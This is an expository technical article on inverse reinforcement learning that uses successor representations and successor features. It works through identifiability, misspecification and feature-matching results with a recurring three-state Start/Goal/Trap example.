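# Recovering a reward function from expert demonstrations with successor representations, and whether the reward transfers to new tasks

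## Rewards, demonstrations and successor representations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's goals from its recorded behaviour. The agent may be a driver, a helicopter pilot, an animal or a computer program. An observer sees the situations the agent meets and the actions it takes, and looks for a reward function that would explain those actions if the agent were seeking high reward. A reward function is a rule that gives each situation a number. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) proposed using IRL to teach machines skills by example and to find out what reward a natural system is optimising.

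The successor representation comes from forward reinforcement learning, where a designer supplies the reward and wants the behaviour. For each starting state, it lists how often the agent is expected to visit every state if it keeps acting as it does now, with later visits counting for less. The value of the starting state is the sum of these visits, each weighted by the reward in the state visited. Because this relation is linear, researchers have tried in several ways to work backwards from demonstrations, estimating the expert's future visits and solving for the reward. These methods do not all recover the same thing, because a signal good enough to train an imitator, the reward the expert was pursuing, and features that a learner can reuse on later tasks are not necessarily the same.

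### The decision problem and its inverse

Almost all of this work assumes a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of repeated choice. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the dynamics, a reward function and a discount factor. The dynamics p(s′ | s, a) are the probabilities of reaching each next state s′ after taking action a in state s. The process is "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. The agent's policy π(a | s) is the probability that it chooses action a in state s.

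The discount factor γ is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. A reward that arrives t steps from now counts for γ^t of its face value, and the agent tries to maximise the expected discounted sum

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The value V(s) of a state s is this expected sum when the agent starts in s and follows its policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the same sum when the agent starts in s, takes any action a, and then follows the policy. An optimal policy maximizes the value of every state.

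A world with three states, Start, Goal and Trap, shows how these quantities behave. At Start the agent can go left, which always leads to Goal, or right, which always leads to Trap. Goal and Trap are absorbing, so their only action returns the agent to the same state. The discount factor is 0.9, and the true reward is 1 for each step at Goal and 0 elsewhere. The value of Goal is therefore 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and the value of Trap is 0. Going left from Start earns no reward on the first step and reaches Goal one step later, so Q(Start, left) = 0.9 × 10 = 9. Since Q(Start, right) = 0, the expert goes left.

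IRL reverses reinforcement learning, which starts from the rewards and looks for a policy. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines IRL as finding the reward that best explains an expert's behavior, given an MDP without its reward and either the expert's policy or a set of trajectories (sequences of states and actions). Classical methods also assume that the learner knows the dynamics and that the expert acts optimally. In the three-state world, the data would be "Start, left, Goal, Goal, Goal" and so on, and the unknowns are the three states' rewards. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out that several rewards usually fit one policy. Even perfect data can therefore leave the reward partly undetermined.

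A simpler alternative is to copy the expert's policy by supervised learning, from states to actions. This may be enough for a learner that will face exactly the expert's situation, but the reward should still apply after changes that make the copied policy fail. Ng and Russell called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. Arora and Doshi argue that even a small change in the dynamics, such as more noise in the effects of actions, can make a learned policy useless, with no straightforward way to repair it, whereas the reward stays the same.

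If the two exits at Start are swapped, a learner that copied the expert still goes left, lands in Trap and earns nothing. A learner that has the true reward can plan again, go right and collect 9. To do so, it must know or discover the new dynamics and solve the decision problem again, which can take a lot of data or computation. It must also have learned the right reward in the first place.

Another, more practical motive is that rewards are hard to write by hand. Arora and Doshi give the example of a car merging into motorway traffic. A designer might give +1 for each action that reduces the car's speed relative to the car beside it and −1 for each that increases it, but this reward doesn't account for the room the car leaves in front and behind. Each fix requires more tuning. Engineers building a well-known helicopter controller instead used IRL to learn an expert pilot's preferences over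 24 features from recorded flights, then trained the controller on the resulting reward.

### Counting future visits

Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, introduced the successor representation (SR) for a purpose that had nothing to do with inferring rewards. The question was when a learner should treat two states as alike, and Dayan's answer was that it should do so when the same states tend to follow them. The SR makes this exact. For a fixed policy, M(s, j) is the expected discounted number of visits to state j by an agent that starts in s:

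M(s, j) = E[ Σₜ γ^t · 1{sₜ = j} | s₀ = s ],

where 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

A matrix formula follows directly. Let P be the table of one-step transition probabilities under the policy, so that P(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a | s) p(s′ | s, a). The entries of P^t are then the probabilities of being in each state t steps later, and discounting and adding them gives

M = I + γP + γ²P² + … = (I − γP)⁻¹.

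Multiplying the series by (I − γP) confirms the last step, because every term cancels except the identity matrix I. Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman use the form (I − γP)⁻¹ in *Design Principles of the Hippocampal Cognitive Map*, which proposes the SR as a model of place cells, the brain cells that fire when an animal is in a particular location. The matrix in Dayan's 1993 paper was slightly different. Dayan worked with a process that eventually stops, and summed the powers of its transition matrix Q without a discount, which gives (I − Q)⁻¹. The two agree if γ is read as the chance of continuing after each step and 1 − γ as the chance of stopping.

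For the expert in the three-state world, we can count discounted visits without inverting a matrix. An agent that begins at Start visits it once, with weight 1, and is at Goal on every later step, for 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 discounted visits. It never visits Trap. An agent that begins at Goal makes 10 discounted visits to Goal, and one that begins at Trap makes 10 to Trap.

| Starting from | Visits to Start | Visits to Goal | Visits to Trap | Row sum | Value under the true reward |
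|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 9 | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Goal | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Trap | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Every row sums to 10, and this is no accident of the example. At each step the agent is in exactly one state, so the visits in any row must add up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), whatever the policy and whatever the dynamics. The values in the last column come from weighting the visits by the reward:

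V(s) = Σⱼ M(s, j) r(j).

For Start this is 1 × 0 + 9 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 9, the figure that the direct calculation gave.

Sources differ on whether the count includes the current state. The survey *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) count from the next state, which puts an extra P in front of the inverse. With that convention, the Start row would be (0, 10, 0) and Start would be worth 10. (Murphy's matrix formula for the feature version below does count the current state, though the sum it is meant to equal does not.) Multiplying the next-state matrix by γ and adding I gives the matrix that includes the current state.

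The SR obeys a recursion of the same kind as the value function. For values, the Bellman equation is V(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P(s, s′) V(s′): the worth of a state is its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of whatever comes next. For visits it is

M(s, j) = 1{s = j} + γ Σ P(s, s′) M(s′, j).

Column j of the matrix is thus the value function of a task that gives a reward of 1 for each step in state j and 0 in all other states.

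This recursion lets a learner estimate M from experience without knowing P. The method is temporal-difference (TD) learning, which nudges each prediction towards the prediction made one step later. After seeing the agent move from s to s′, the learner updates the whole row for s:

M(s, j) ← M(s, j) + η [ 1{s = j} + γM(s′, j) − M(s, j) ],

with a small step size η. Take η = 0.1, the default in the simulations of Stachenfeld and colleagues, and a table of zeros. The first move from Start to Goal raises the Start entry of the Start row to 0.1 and leaves its Goal entry at 0, because the learner does not yet know that Goal leads anywhere. The next step, from Goal to Goal, raises Goal's own entry to 0.1. Only when the expert sets out from Start a second time does the news travel back, and the Goal entry of the Start row becomes 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009. After many repetitions the entries settle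 at 1 and 9, where the bracket is zero.

That update doesn't use the reward. It needs only states and their successors, which a demonstration contains, so an observer can learn the expert's SR without knowing the expert's reward. But the observer learns it only for states the expert visits. Demonstrations that begin at Start never enter Trap, so the Trap row keeps its initial values.

The SR is also specific to one policy. An agent that tossed a fair coin at Start would have the row (1, 4.5, 4.5), and the value of Start would be 4.5 under the same reward. Carvalho and colleagues show this effect in a small maze, where the discounted number of visits to one square on the route to the goal is 0.16 for an agent that moves at random and 0.66 for one that takes the shortest path to the goal.

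Their survey places the SR between the two main families of reinforcement learning methods. Model-based methods store the dynamics and the reward and simulate the future when needed, so they adapt easily but compute slowly. Model-free methods store values that are quick to look up but slow to relearn after any change. The SR stores expected future visits to each state separately from the reward. If the reward changes, a single weighted sum gives the new value of the old policy. If a route closes, many entries become wrong at once, and the table alone can't be used to correct them because it doesn't store the individual transitions.

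### From states to features

A table with a row and a column for every state is hopeless for camera images or the joint angles of a robot. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the count of states with a running total of features. Describe each state and action by a vector of base features φ(s, a), and suppose that the reward is a weighted sum of them:

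r(s, a) = φ(s, a)·w.

The weights w are the preference vector. Barreto and colleagues give the example of a firm whose production lines are stable while prices vary. The features are the quantities of each good the firm makes, and the preference vector lists their prices.

The successor features ψ(s, a) are the expected discounted sum of base features that the agent will collect after taking action a in state s and following its policy from then on. Action values come out in three lines:

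Q(s, a) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

= E[ φ₀·w + γφ₁·w + γ²φ₂·w + … ]

= E[ φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + … ]·w = ψ(s, a)·w.

The last line follows because w is constant over time, so it can move outside the sum and the expectation. Successor features satisfy their own Bellman equation, ψ(s, a) = φ(s, a) + γE[ψ(s′, a′)], and TD learning applies as before, with a vector of features in place of the visit indicator. When φ is one-hot, with one entry per state that equals 1 in that state and 0 otherwise, ψ is the SR again. In the three-state world, this gives ψ(Start, left) = (1, 9, 0) and ψ(Start, right) = (1, 0, 9). With w = (0, 1, 0), the action values are 9 for left and 0 for right.

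Barreto and colleagues note that the linear form loses no generality in principle, since one of the features could be the reward itself. This helps little in IRL, where the reward is what the learner is trying to recover. Any other choice of features limits which rewards the learner can express. Suppose the only feature in the three-state world were "the agent is in an absorbing state". Goal and Trap would have the same feature value, left and right would both have successor features of 9, and no weight could explain why the expert prefers left.

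The idea is much the same across papers, but the notation varies. In *PsiPhi-Learning*, Filos, Lyle and colleagues (2021) call the base features cumulants, write both kinds of feature in capitals, and use "task", "goal" and "preferences" almost interchangeably, but their formula for the action value is the same. Zhu, Gordon and colleagues (2017) trained an agent to do chores in simulated kitchens. Their paper, *Visual Semantic Planning using Deep Successor Representations*, derives the same formula and describes ψ as a kind of expected future "feature occupancy".

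IRL researchers had already been computing successor features under the name "expected feature counts", as Arora and Doshi point out. The usual method is to add up the discounted features along each demonstration and average over the demonstrations. Short recordings bias this estimate. If each demonstration of the three-state task stops after ten states, the average number of discounted visits to Goal is about 5.5, while the true figure is 9. TD learning on the same recordings is more accurate, because the repeated step from Goal to Goal is enough to work out the rest of the sum.

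The base features φ describe the world and the preference vector w represents the goal. Neither depends on how anyone behaves. The successor features ψ depend on the policy, the dynamics, the discount factor and the choice of φ. Barreto and colleagues let φ depend on the next state too. The average of such a feature over next states changes with the dynamics, but the rule for computing the feature from a given transition does not.

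Although Q = ψ·w separates ψ from w, the two are unrelated only for an arbitrary policy. An expert's ψ depends on w because the expert chose its policy based on w. In (1, 9, 0), for example, the 9 is there because Goal gives a reward. IRL relies on this dependence, since it could not recover the expert's preferences from visits that those preferences did not affect.

### What can change between tasks

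"Transfer" covers several different situations, and the part of the apparatus that a learner can carry over differs from one to the next.

In transfer to a new goal, the dynamics stay the same and the reward changes. This is the only kind of transfer that Barreto and colleagues study. If the new reward is still a weighted sum of the same features, the learner keeps φ and replaces w. The expert's ψ still correctly predicts what the expert's policy would do, so multiplying it by the new w gives the value of that policy under the new goal. If the reward moves from Goal to Trap, w becomes (0, 0, 1). Going left, as the expert did, is now worth 0, while ψ(Start, right)·w = 9, so the learner switches to going right. In a larger world, the best behaviour for the new goal may be unlike anything the expert did, and the learner then needs new successor features. Generalised policy improvement, a rule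 for choosing among several old policies state by state, can still give it a good start. None of this uses the expert's own w, so an agent can do very well at new goals even after getting the expert's reward wrong.

In transfer to new dynamics, the opposite case, the reward stays the same but the effects of actions change, so φ and w carry over and ψ does not. If the exits at Start are swapped, the stored ψ(Start, left) = (1, 9, 0) still gives the action a value of 9, but its true successor features are now (1, 0, 9) and its true value is 0. Barreto and colleagues count it as an advantage of the factored form that a learner has to relearn only the part that has changed. When the dynamics change, however, that part is ψ, which is harder to relearn than w. The argument for recovering rewards instead of copying policies relies on transfer to new dynamics, which depends entirely on w being correct.

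Even when the dynamics and reward are unchanged, the learner may reach states that the demonstrations never visited, perhaps only because it started from a different place. Arora and Doshi treat this as one of the central challenges of IRL. φ carries over only if the learner can compute the new state's features, and w only if those features also occurred in the demonstrations. With one-hot features, w can't carry over to an unseen state because each state has its own weight. From demonstrations that begin at Start, the learner can infer at most that the expert chose not to go to Trap. Features that several states share transfer better. If Goal is green and the learner reaches another green state, a positive weight on green carries over, which is correct if the expert cared about green but wrong if Goal merely happened to be that colour. The demonstrations also don't provide the expert's ψ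 for unseen states, so the learner must either compute it from known dynamics and a guess at what the expert would do there, or rely on a neural network to extrapolate.

Outside constructed examples, these changes tend to occur together. If a household robot learns from recordings of its owner tidying one kitchen and is then moved to another, the cupboards will open differently, some objects will not have appeared in any of the recordings, and the robot may also have a different task.

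## What demonstrations can determine about a reward

An observer with unlimited demonstrations would know the expert's policy exactly. If the observer also knew the dynamics and the discount factor, no algorithm could resolve any remaining ambiguity about the reward from demonstrations. How much ambiguity remains depends on how the expert turns rewards into actions, and an expert that makes occasional mistakes reveals much more about the reward than a perfect one.

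### Rewards that make a policy optimal

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell worked out which rewards r(s), depending only on the state, make a given policy optimal. A policy is optimal when taking a different action once and then returning to the policy never gives a higher expected return than following the policy throughout. Checking these single departures is enough because any better policy must include at least one that is an improvement on its own.

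The proof, which Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sets out for university students, begins by writing this as an inequality. Let P_a be the counterpart of the expert's P for an agent that always takes action a. For every state s and every alternative action a,

r(s) + γ Σ P(s, s′) V(s′) ≥ r(s) + γ Σ P_a(s, s′) V(s′).

The reward r(s) is the same on both sides and cancels, and so does γ. The expert's values are V = (I − γP)⁻¹r, which leaves

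(P − P_a)(I − γP)⁻¹ r ≥ 0.

The inverse in the middle is the SR of the expert's policy. It turns a condition about long-run value into linear inequalities in the unknown rewards, one for each state and alternative action. In the three-state world, only Start offers a choice, so there is one inequality. The difference between the two exits is (0, 1, −1). Multiplying it by the SR gives (0, 10, −10), so the condition becomes r(Goal) ≥ r(Trap).

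Successor features make the same point more directly. If the reward is φ·w, then Q = ψ·w, and the expert's action a_E is optimal when

ψ(s, a_E)·w ≥ ψ(s, a)·w

for every other action a, where ψ belongs to the expert's policy. For the three-state expert, ψ(Start, left) − ψ(Start, right) = (1, 9, 0) − (1, 0, 9) = (0, 9, −9). This is the earlier row multiplied by γ, so it leads to the same conclusion. The observer needs the dynamics to compute ψ(Start, right), since the expert never goes right.

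Multiplying any solution w of these inequalities by a positive number gives another solution, and so does adding two solutions together. The solutions therefore form a cone with its tip at zero. Zero is always a solution because every policy is optimal when all rewards are zero. Arora and Doshi give the all-zero reward as an example of the degenerate explanations that make IRL ambiguous. Requiring the expert's action to be strictly better excludes zero but not much else. For example, the weights (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, −1) and (−5, −1, −2) all lead to the same optimal behaviour, but they describe different experts. The first is drawn to Goal, the second is indifferent to Goal and wants to stay out of Trap, and the third dislikes every state, but Goal least.

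Ng and Russell recognised that behaviour does not determine the exact reward. Amin and Singh (2016) recount in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that much of the later work developed heuristics for choosing among the rewards that fit the behaviour. A heuristic gives the observer a single answer, but the preference for that answer comes from the heuristic's designer, not the expert.

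A perfect expert's demonstrations also don't show how the options it rejects compare with each other. If Start had a third exit, leading to a state called Swamp, an expert that always went left would never reveal whether Trap or Swamp was worse. Knowing all the optimal actions is enough to act optimally in the same environment, but Skalse and Abate prove that it doesn't determine how the reward ranks the other policies, except in some special cases such as a world with one state and two actions.

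### An expert that sometimes errs

Most modern methods assume a less reliable expert. In the maximum causal entropy model, which Ziebart developed, the expert maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random:

E[ Σₜ γ^t ( r(sₜ, aₜ) + αH(π(· | sₜ)) ) ].

H is the entropy of the expert's choice of action in a state. It is 0 when the expert is certain to take one action and log 2, about 0.69, when it is equally likely to take either of two. The temperature α sets how much weight entropy gets relative to reward. Skalse and Abate suggest that this might be a fair description of people because someone with limited abilities will tend to avoid plans that a single mistake would ruin.

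The best policy for this objective has a simple form. Its values obey a softened Bellman equation,

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)], V(s) = α log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/α),

and the expert takes each action with probability

π(a | s) = exp( (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / α ).

This expert is soft-optimal, meaning it is more likely to choose better actions but gives every action a nonzero probability. As α shrinks towards zero, V(s) approaches the value of the best action and the expert's policy approaches an ordinary optimal policy.

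Dividing the probabilities of two actions removes V(s) and leaves

log( π(a | s) / π(b | s) ) = ( Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) ) / α.

An observer can measure how much better one action is than another, in units of the temperature, from how often an entropy-regularised expert takes each. If the expert were a perfect optimiser, the observer could learn only which action is better. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland et al., 2022) shows that many other smooth penalties on certainty can replace entropy without changing the identifiability conditions. The result doesn't extend to an expert that always takes its best action, or to one that does so except for a fixed share of random moves, because the size of the difference between actions doesn't affect how often either expert chooses them.

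Another common model, Boltzmann rationality, applies the exponential rule to the ordinary optimal action values and leaves out the bonus for future randomness. In the three-state world this makes no difference, because the expert has no choices left after Start. But suppose Trap contains two buttons that do nothing. At temperature 1, a maximum-entropy expert collects a bonus of log 2 on every step in Trap, which is worth 9 × 0.69 ≈ 6.2 from Start. If Goal gives a reward of 0.5 per step, going left is worth 4.5, so this expert goes right about 85% of the time even though Trap gives no reward. An observer who assumed the expert was Boltzmann-rational would conclude that Trap gives more reward than Goal.

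### What a soft-optimal expert leaves open

Even with the right model, part of the reward stays hidden. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell described a way of changing a reward that leaves the best behaviour as it was. Choose any function Φ that gives a number to each state, called a potential, and set

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s).

The agent receives the discounted potential of each state it enters and pays it back on leaving. Along any trajectory, the discounted additions are

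(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = −Φ(s₀),

since every term except −Φ(s₀) appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The agent can't change where it starts, so potential shaping moves the return of every policy by the same amount. Every action value in a state s falls by Φ(s), the differences between actions are unaffected, and a soft-optimal expert behaves exactly as before.

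For a soft-optimal expert, potential shaping is also the only thing that stays hidden, at least when the reward depends on the state and action alone. The proof takes one rearrangement of the equations above:

r(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

Here the observer knows everything on the right except V. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that replacing V with any function v gives a reward that produces the observed policy and has v as its value function. The reward from another function v′ minus the reward from v is (v′ − v)(s) − γE[(v′ − v)(s′)], which is potential shaping with Φ = v − v′.

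Economists reached this result much earlier in work on dynamic discrete choice, which fits similar models to people's decisions over time. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces the theorem to a 2002 paper by Magnac and Thesmar. In machine learning, Skalse and colleagues extended it in 2023 to rewards that depend on the next state as well. These rewards can also change without affecting the expert's behavior if their expected value stays the same. For example, if an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, the expert will act the same way whether the reward is 1 for reaching either state or 2 for one and 0 for the other. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the theorem to tasks of fixed length with continuous states and actions, where the observer also can't determine the reward for events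 that never happen.

*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) uses a geometric view of the theorem. In this view, each policy is represented by its discounted visits to every state–action pair, counted from the usual starting point. The visits to a state must equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals, so the visit counts of all policies lie in a flat set. The shaping rewards are the directions perpendicular to that set, so moving the reward along them changes every policy's return by the same amount. These directions span as many dimensions as there are states. If every state has n actions, the observer can therefore learn n − 1 numbers per state.

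The simplest choice, v = 0, gives the reward α log π(a | s), which is the temperature times the logarithm of the expert's action probability. For an expert in a three-state environment that goes left 99% of the time at temperature 1, the reward is −0.01 for going left, −4.6 for going right, and 0 in both Goal and Trap. An agent with this reward gains nothing by being in Goal rather than Trap, yet it behaves exactly like the expert. This doesn't matter while the environment stays the same. Skalse and Abate prove that all the rewards consistent with a soft-optimal expert's behaviour rank every policy in the same order, provided that the dynamics and the discount factor don't change. If the exits were swapped, however, this reward would still favour going left, which would then lead to Trap.

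Researchers who need a single reward to estimate can pick one from the set consistent with the demonstrations. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines a canonical least-squares reward and studies how well an observer can estimate it. This makes the statistical problem precise, but the choice is a convention, and the expert's actual reward may be a different one in the set.

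### Which weights the expert reveals

Requiring the reward to be a weighted sum of features rules out most potential functions, because the rewards they produce may not have that form. The remaining ambiguity comes from changes to the weights w that do not affect the expert's behaviour.

Adding a vector d to the weights w adds φ·d to the reward. By the shaping theorem, the expert's policy stays the same only if φ·d is a shaping reward. In that case, every policy collects the same expected discounted sum of φ·d from a given starting state, and that sum is ψ·d. Conversely, if every policy collects the same sum g(s) from each state s, then φ(s, a)·d = g(s) − γE[g(s′)], which is potential shaping with Φ = −g. So the direction d is unidentifiable exactly when all policies have the same expected successor features along d from each starting state.

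Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's 2026 paper states this in terms of the "feature advantage", which is an action's successor features minus their average under the expert's policy in that state. A direction is unidentifiable when the feature advantage along it is zero for every action. The unidentifiable directions don't depend on the true w, so an observer can find them from the features and the environment before seeing any demonstrations.

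In the three-state world with one-hot features, the only choice is between left and right at Start, which makes the test easy:

| Direction d | Change to the reward | ψ(Start, left)·d | ψ(Start, right)·d | Identifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | Start pays more | 1 | 1 | No |
| (0, 1, 1) | Goal and Trap both pay more | 9 | 9 | No |
| (1, 1, 1) | Every state pays more | 10 | 10 | No |
| (0, 1, −1) | Goal pays more, Trap less | 9 | −9 | Yes |

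An agent that begins at Start visits it once whatever it does next, so the weight on Start is free. Raising Goal and Trap together is free as well, since the agent ends up in one or the other for the same number of steps. Only the difference w(Goal) − w(Trap) affects behaviour. If the expert goes left 99% of the time at temperature 1, then

9 × ( w(Goal) − w(Trap) ) = log(0.99/0.01) ≈ 4.6,

and the difference is about 0.51.

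The true difference in the running example is 1, and an expert with that reward at temperature 1 would go right only about once in 8,100 attempts. An expert that goes right once in a hundred must have either a reward difference about half as large or a temperature of about 2, and its choices at Start can't distinguish the two. An observer who fixes the temperature at 1 is therefore choosing the unit in which the reward is measured. *Model Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Structural Risk Minimization* (2023) has a similar ambiguity in its condition for linear rewards, since any positive multiple of a solution also satisfies it.

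Which weights are free also depends on the actions available to the expert. If the expert could also wait at Start, then waiting once before going left would have successor features (1, 0, 0) + 0.9 × (1, 9, 0) = (1.9, 8.1, 0). Compared with leaving at once, this replaces 0.9 discounted visits to Goal with 0.9 to Start, so w(Goal) − w(Start) could be inferred from how often the expert waits. The only free direction would then be (1, 1, 1), which adds the same constant to every weight, and no choice can determine that constant in a discounted task that never ends.

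A direction may be identifiable in principle but hard to estimate from a limited number of demonstrations. An expert with the true reward at temperature 1 errs so rarely that an observer with 1,000 demonstrations will usually see no errors. In that case, increasing the estimated difference between Goal and Trap always improves the fit, so there is no finite best estimate. The 2026 paper measures how sharply the fit worsens with errors in a given direction, using the average squared feature advantage along that direction, divided by the temperature. If this measure is positive in every direction, the squared error in w, weighted by the measure, falls in proportion to one over the number of demonstrations. That rate holds only once there are enough demonstrations, and the number required grows as the measure's smallest value across directions falls.

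### Choosing the features

The designer of an IRL system usually picks the features, and picking too few or too many causes problems. Suppose a driver takes the toll road on weekdays and the free road on Sundays, and the only feature is the toll paid. The weekday choice requires a weight of at least zero and the Sunday choice a weight of at most zero, so the weight must be zero. The driver presumably cares about something the features leave out, such as time. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (Lazzati et al., 2024) proves a general version for an optimal expert in a class of environments with linear structure. If no hyperplane separates the features of the actions the expert takes from those of the actions it rejects, at any stage of the task, the only linear reward that fits is zero everywhere.

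Adding features makes the true reward easier to express but leaves more of it undetermined. In the three-state world, one weight per state gives three unknowns, and the expert fixes only one combination of them. One weight for each state and action gives four unknowns, and the expert still fixes only one combination. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's 2024 paper notes that limiting the reward to functions of the state can make it identifiable up to a constant, which leaves one free direction. This doesn't happen in the three-state world, where state rewards have two free directions.

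Using fewer features can make the recovered reward look more certain than it is. If the only feature is "the agent is at Goal", then ψ is 9 for left and 0 for right, and the 99% expert's behavior implies a single weight of 0.51. That weight is unique because the designer assumed that Start and Trap are worth nothing. An expert that was just avoiding Trap, with weights (0, 0, −0.51), would behave identically, and the observer would wrongly conclude that it values Goal.

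*Model Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Structural Risk Minimization* proposes choosing among candidate sets of features by weighing how well each fits the demonstrations against how complex it is. This should rule out a set that is clearly too small. With the single feature "the agent is in an absorbing state", for instance, the model predicts that the expert goes left half the time whatever the weight, and a few demonstrations would refute that. But "at Goal" and "at Trap" are equally simple and fit equally well, so no amount of data from this environment would be enough to choose between them.

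### When the observer has the wrong model of the expert

Everything so far assumes that the observer knows how the expert turns rewards into behaviour, but no one knows this for human experts. Skalse and Abate study what happens when the observer assumes the wrong rule for how the expert does this and chooses a reward that would have produced the observed policy under that rule.

Some mistakes about how the expert chooses actions are harmless. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality will infer a reward with the right optimal policies as long as the real expert takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. Many kinds of noisy expert meet this condition, but the maximum-entropy expert that preferred the room with two buttons does not. Ranking all policies correctly is harder. An observer who assumes either the Boltzmann or the maximum-entropy model can have the temperature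 wrong, because that only rescales the reward, but has no guarantee against any other error. An observer who assumes a perfectly optimal expert has no guarantee against any error, even if the aim is only to get the optimal policies right.

Any error in the observer's discount factor, however small, can make the inferred reward badly wrong. On a scale where 0 means that two rewards rank all policies alike and 1 is the greatest possible distance, Skalse and Abate prove that no bound below 0.5 holds for every reward. The same is true of a small error in the dynamics. These results are worrying for human data because people seem to discount the future hyperbolically, with a rate that changes with the delay, and no single γ describes that.

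In a variant of the three-state world, a small error in the assumed discount factor produces a reward that reverses the expert's preference. Suppose that going right gives an immediate one-time reward, which the observer must infer, and that Goal gives a reward of 10 per step, which the observer knows. The expert's discount factor is 0.9, so going left is worth 90. The expert goes left 99% of the time at temperature 1, so the one-time reward must be 90 − 4.6 = 85.4. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.91 values going left at 10 × 0.91/0.09 ≈ 101.1 and infers a one-time reward of 96.5. An agent that used this reward with the correct discount factor would compare 90 with 96.5 and go right.

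If Goal gave a reward of 1 per step instead of 10, the same mistake would do little damage. The true lump sum would be 4.4, the observer would infer 5.5, and left would still be the better choice, with a value of 9. The mistake matters when large rewards nearly cancel, because a small error in weighing the future then outweighs the remaining difference. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every possible reward, including these finely balanced ones. It doesn't show that the observer would get a typical reward badly wrong.

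Skalse and Abate prove another negative result: under any model in which the policy varies continuously with the reward, two policies can be almost identical while the rewards behind them are as different as possible. The proof relies on rewards very close to zero, where the expert acts almost at random whether it slightly likes or slightly dislikes an outcome. For such rewards, even a tiny error in estimating the policy could lead to a very different inferred reward. Skalse and Abate consider these rewards unlikely in practice and suggest excluding them by setting a minimum size.

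Other results bound the error by how far the expert falls short of the assumed ideal. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find that misspecifying the expert, for example by assuming the wrong temperature, adds an error proportional to the expert's suboptimality. The 2024 paper by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour contains a similar extension. These bounds are reassuring for an expert who is nearly optimal by the observer's standard, but much less so for a person with strong, systematic biases. The 2026 paper also gives a weaker guarantee for when the model is wrong. With enough demonstrations, the learned reward reproduces the expert's behavior about as well as any reward in the chosen class could. That is enough for training an imitator, but the reward that best reproduces the behavior under a wrong model need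 not be the expert's own.

The obvious remedy is a better model of the expert, and Skalse and Abate review several attempts to find one. In 2021, Chan, Critch and Dragan tested many models from behavioural psychology and found that a wrong model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the model improves. Learning the model from data has proved difficult. Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that learning people's biases and rewards together from behaviour alone, with a preference for the simplest joint explanation, always allows degenerate answers. In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried learning the two in separate steps and ran into serious practical difficulties.

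## Matching the expert's successor features

A learner can do as well as the expert without resolving any of these ambiguities. If it accumulates the same features as the expert, it collects the same reward, whatever weights the expert gives those features. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) introduced an algorithm based on this observation, and later researchers kept the principle but changed how the learner estimates and matches the features.

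### Why equal features give equal returns

Let ψ_E be the expert's successor features averaged over the usual starting states, and ψ_π the same average for the learner. If the reward is φ·w, the expert's expected return is ψ_E·w and the learner's is ψ_π·w. The difference between them is

|ψ_E·w − ψ_π·w| = |(ψ_E − ψ_π)·w| ≤ ‖ψ_E − ψ_π‖ ‖w‖,

where the double bars stand for the length of a vector. The last step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If w has length at most 1 and the two feature vectors are within ε of each other, the returns differ by at most ε. The learner doesn't need to know w. The expert need not be optimal either, because the proof doesn't depend on how the expert chose its actions.

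The guarantee covers only rewards that are weighted sums of the chosen features. Suppose again that the only feature in the three-state world is "the agent is in an absorbing state". A learner that goes right matches the expert's successor feature value of 9 exactly but earns no reward. Abbeel and Ng show that if the reward is not exactly a weighted sum of the features, the learner's extra loss is at most proportional to the largest error in the fit, so a small error does limited harm. The error is large in this example because Goal and Trap must share one weight.

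Matching can also be written as a game. For a given learner, the least favourable weights of length 1 point along ψ_E − ψ_π, and under those weights the learner falls short of the expert by exactly ‖ψ_E − ψ_π‖. The learner therefore wants to solve

min over π, max over ‖w‖ ≤ 1, of (ψ_E − ψ_π)·w.

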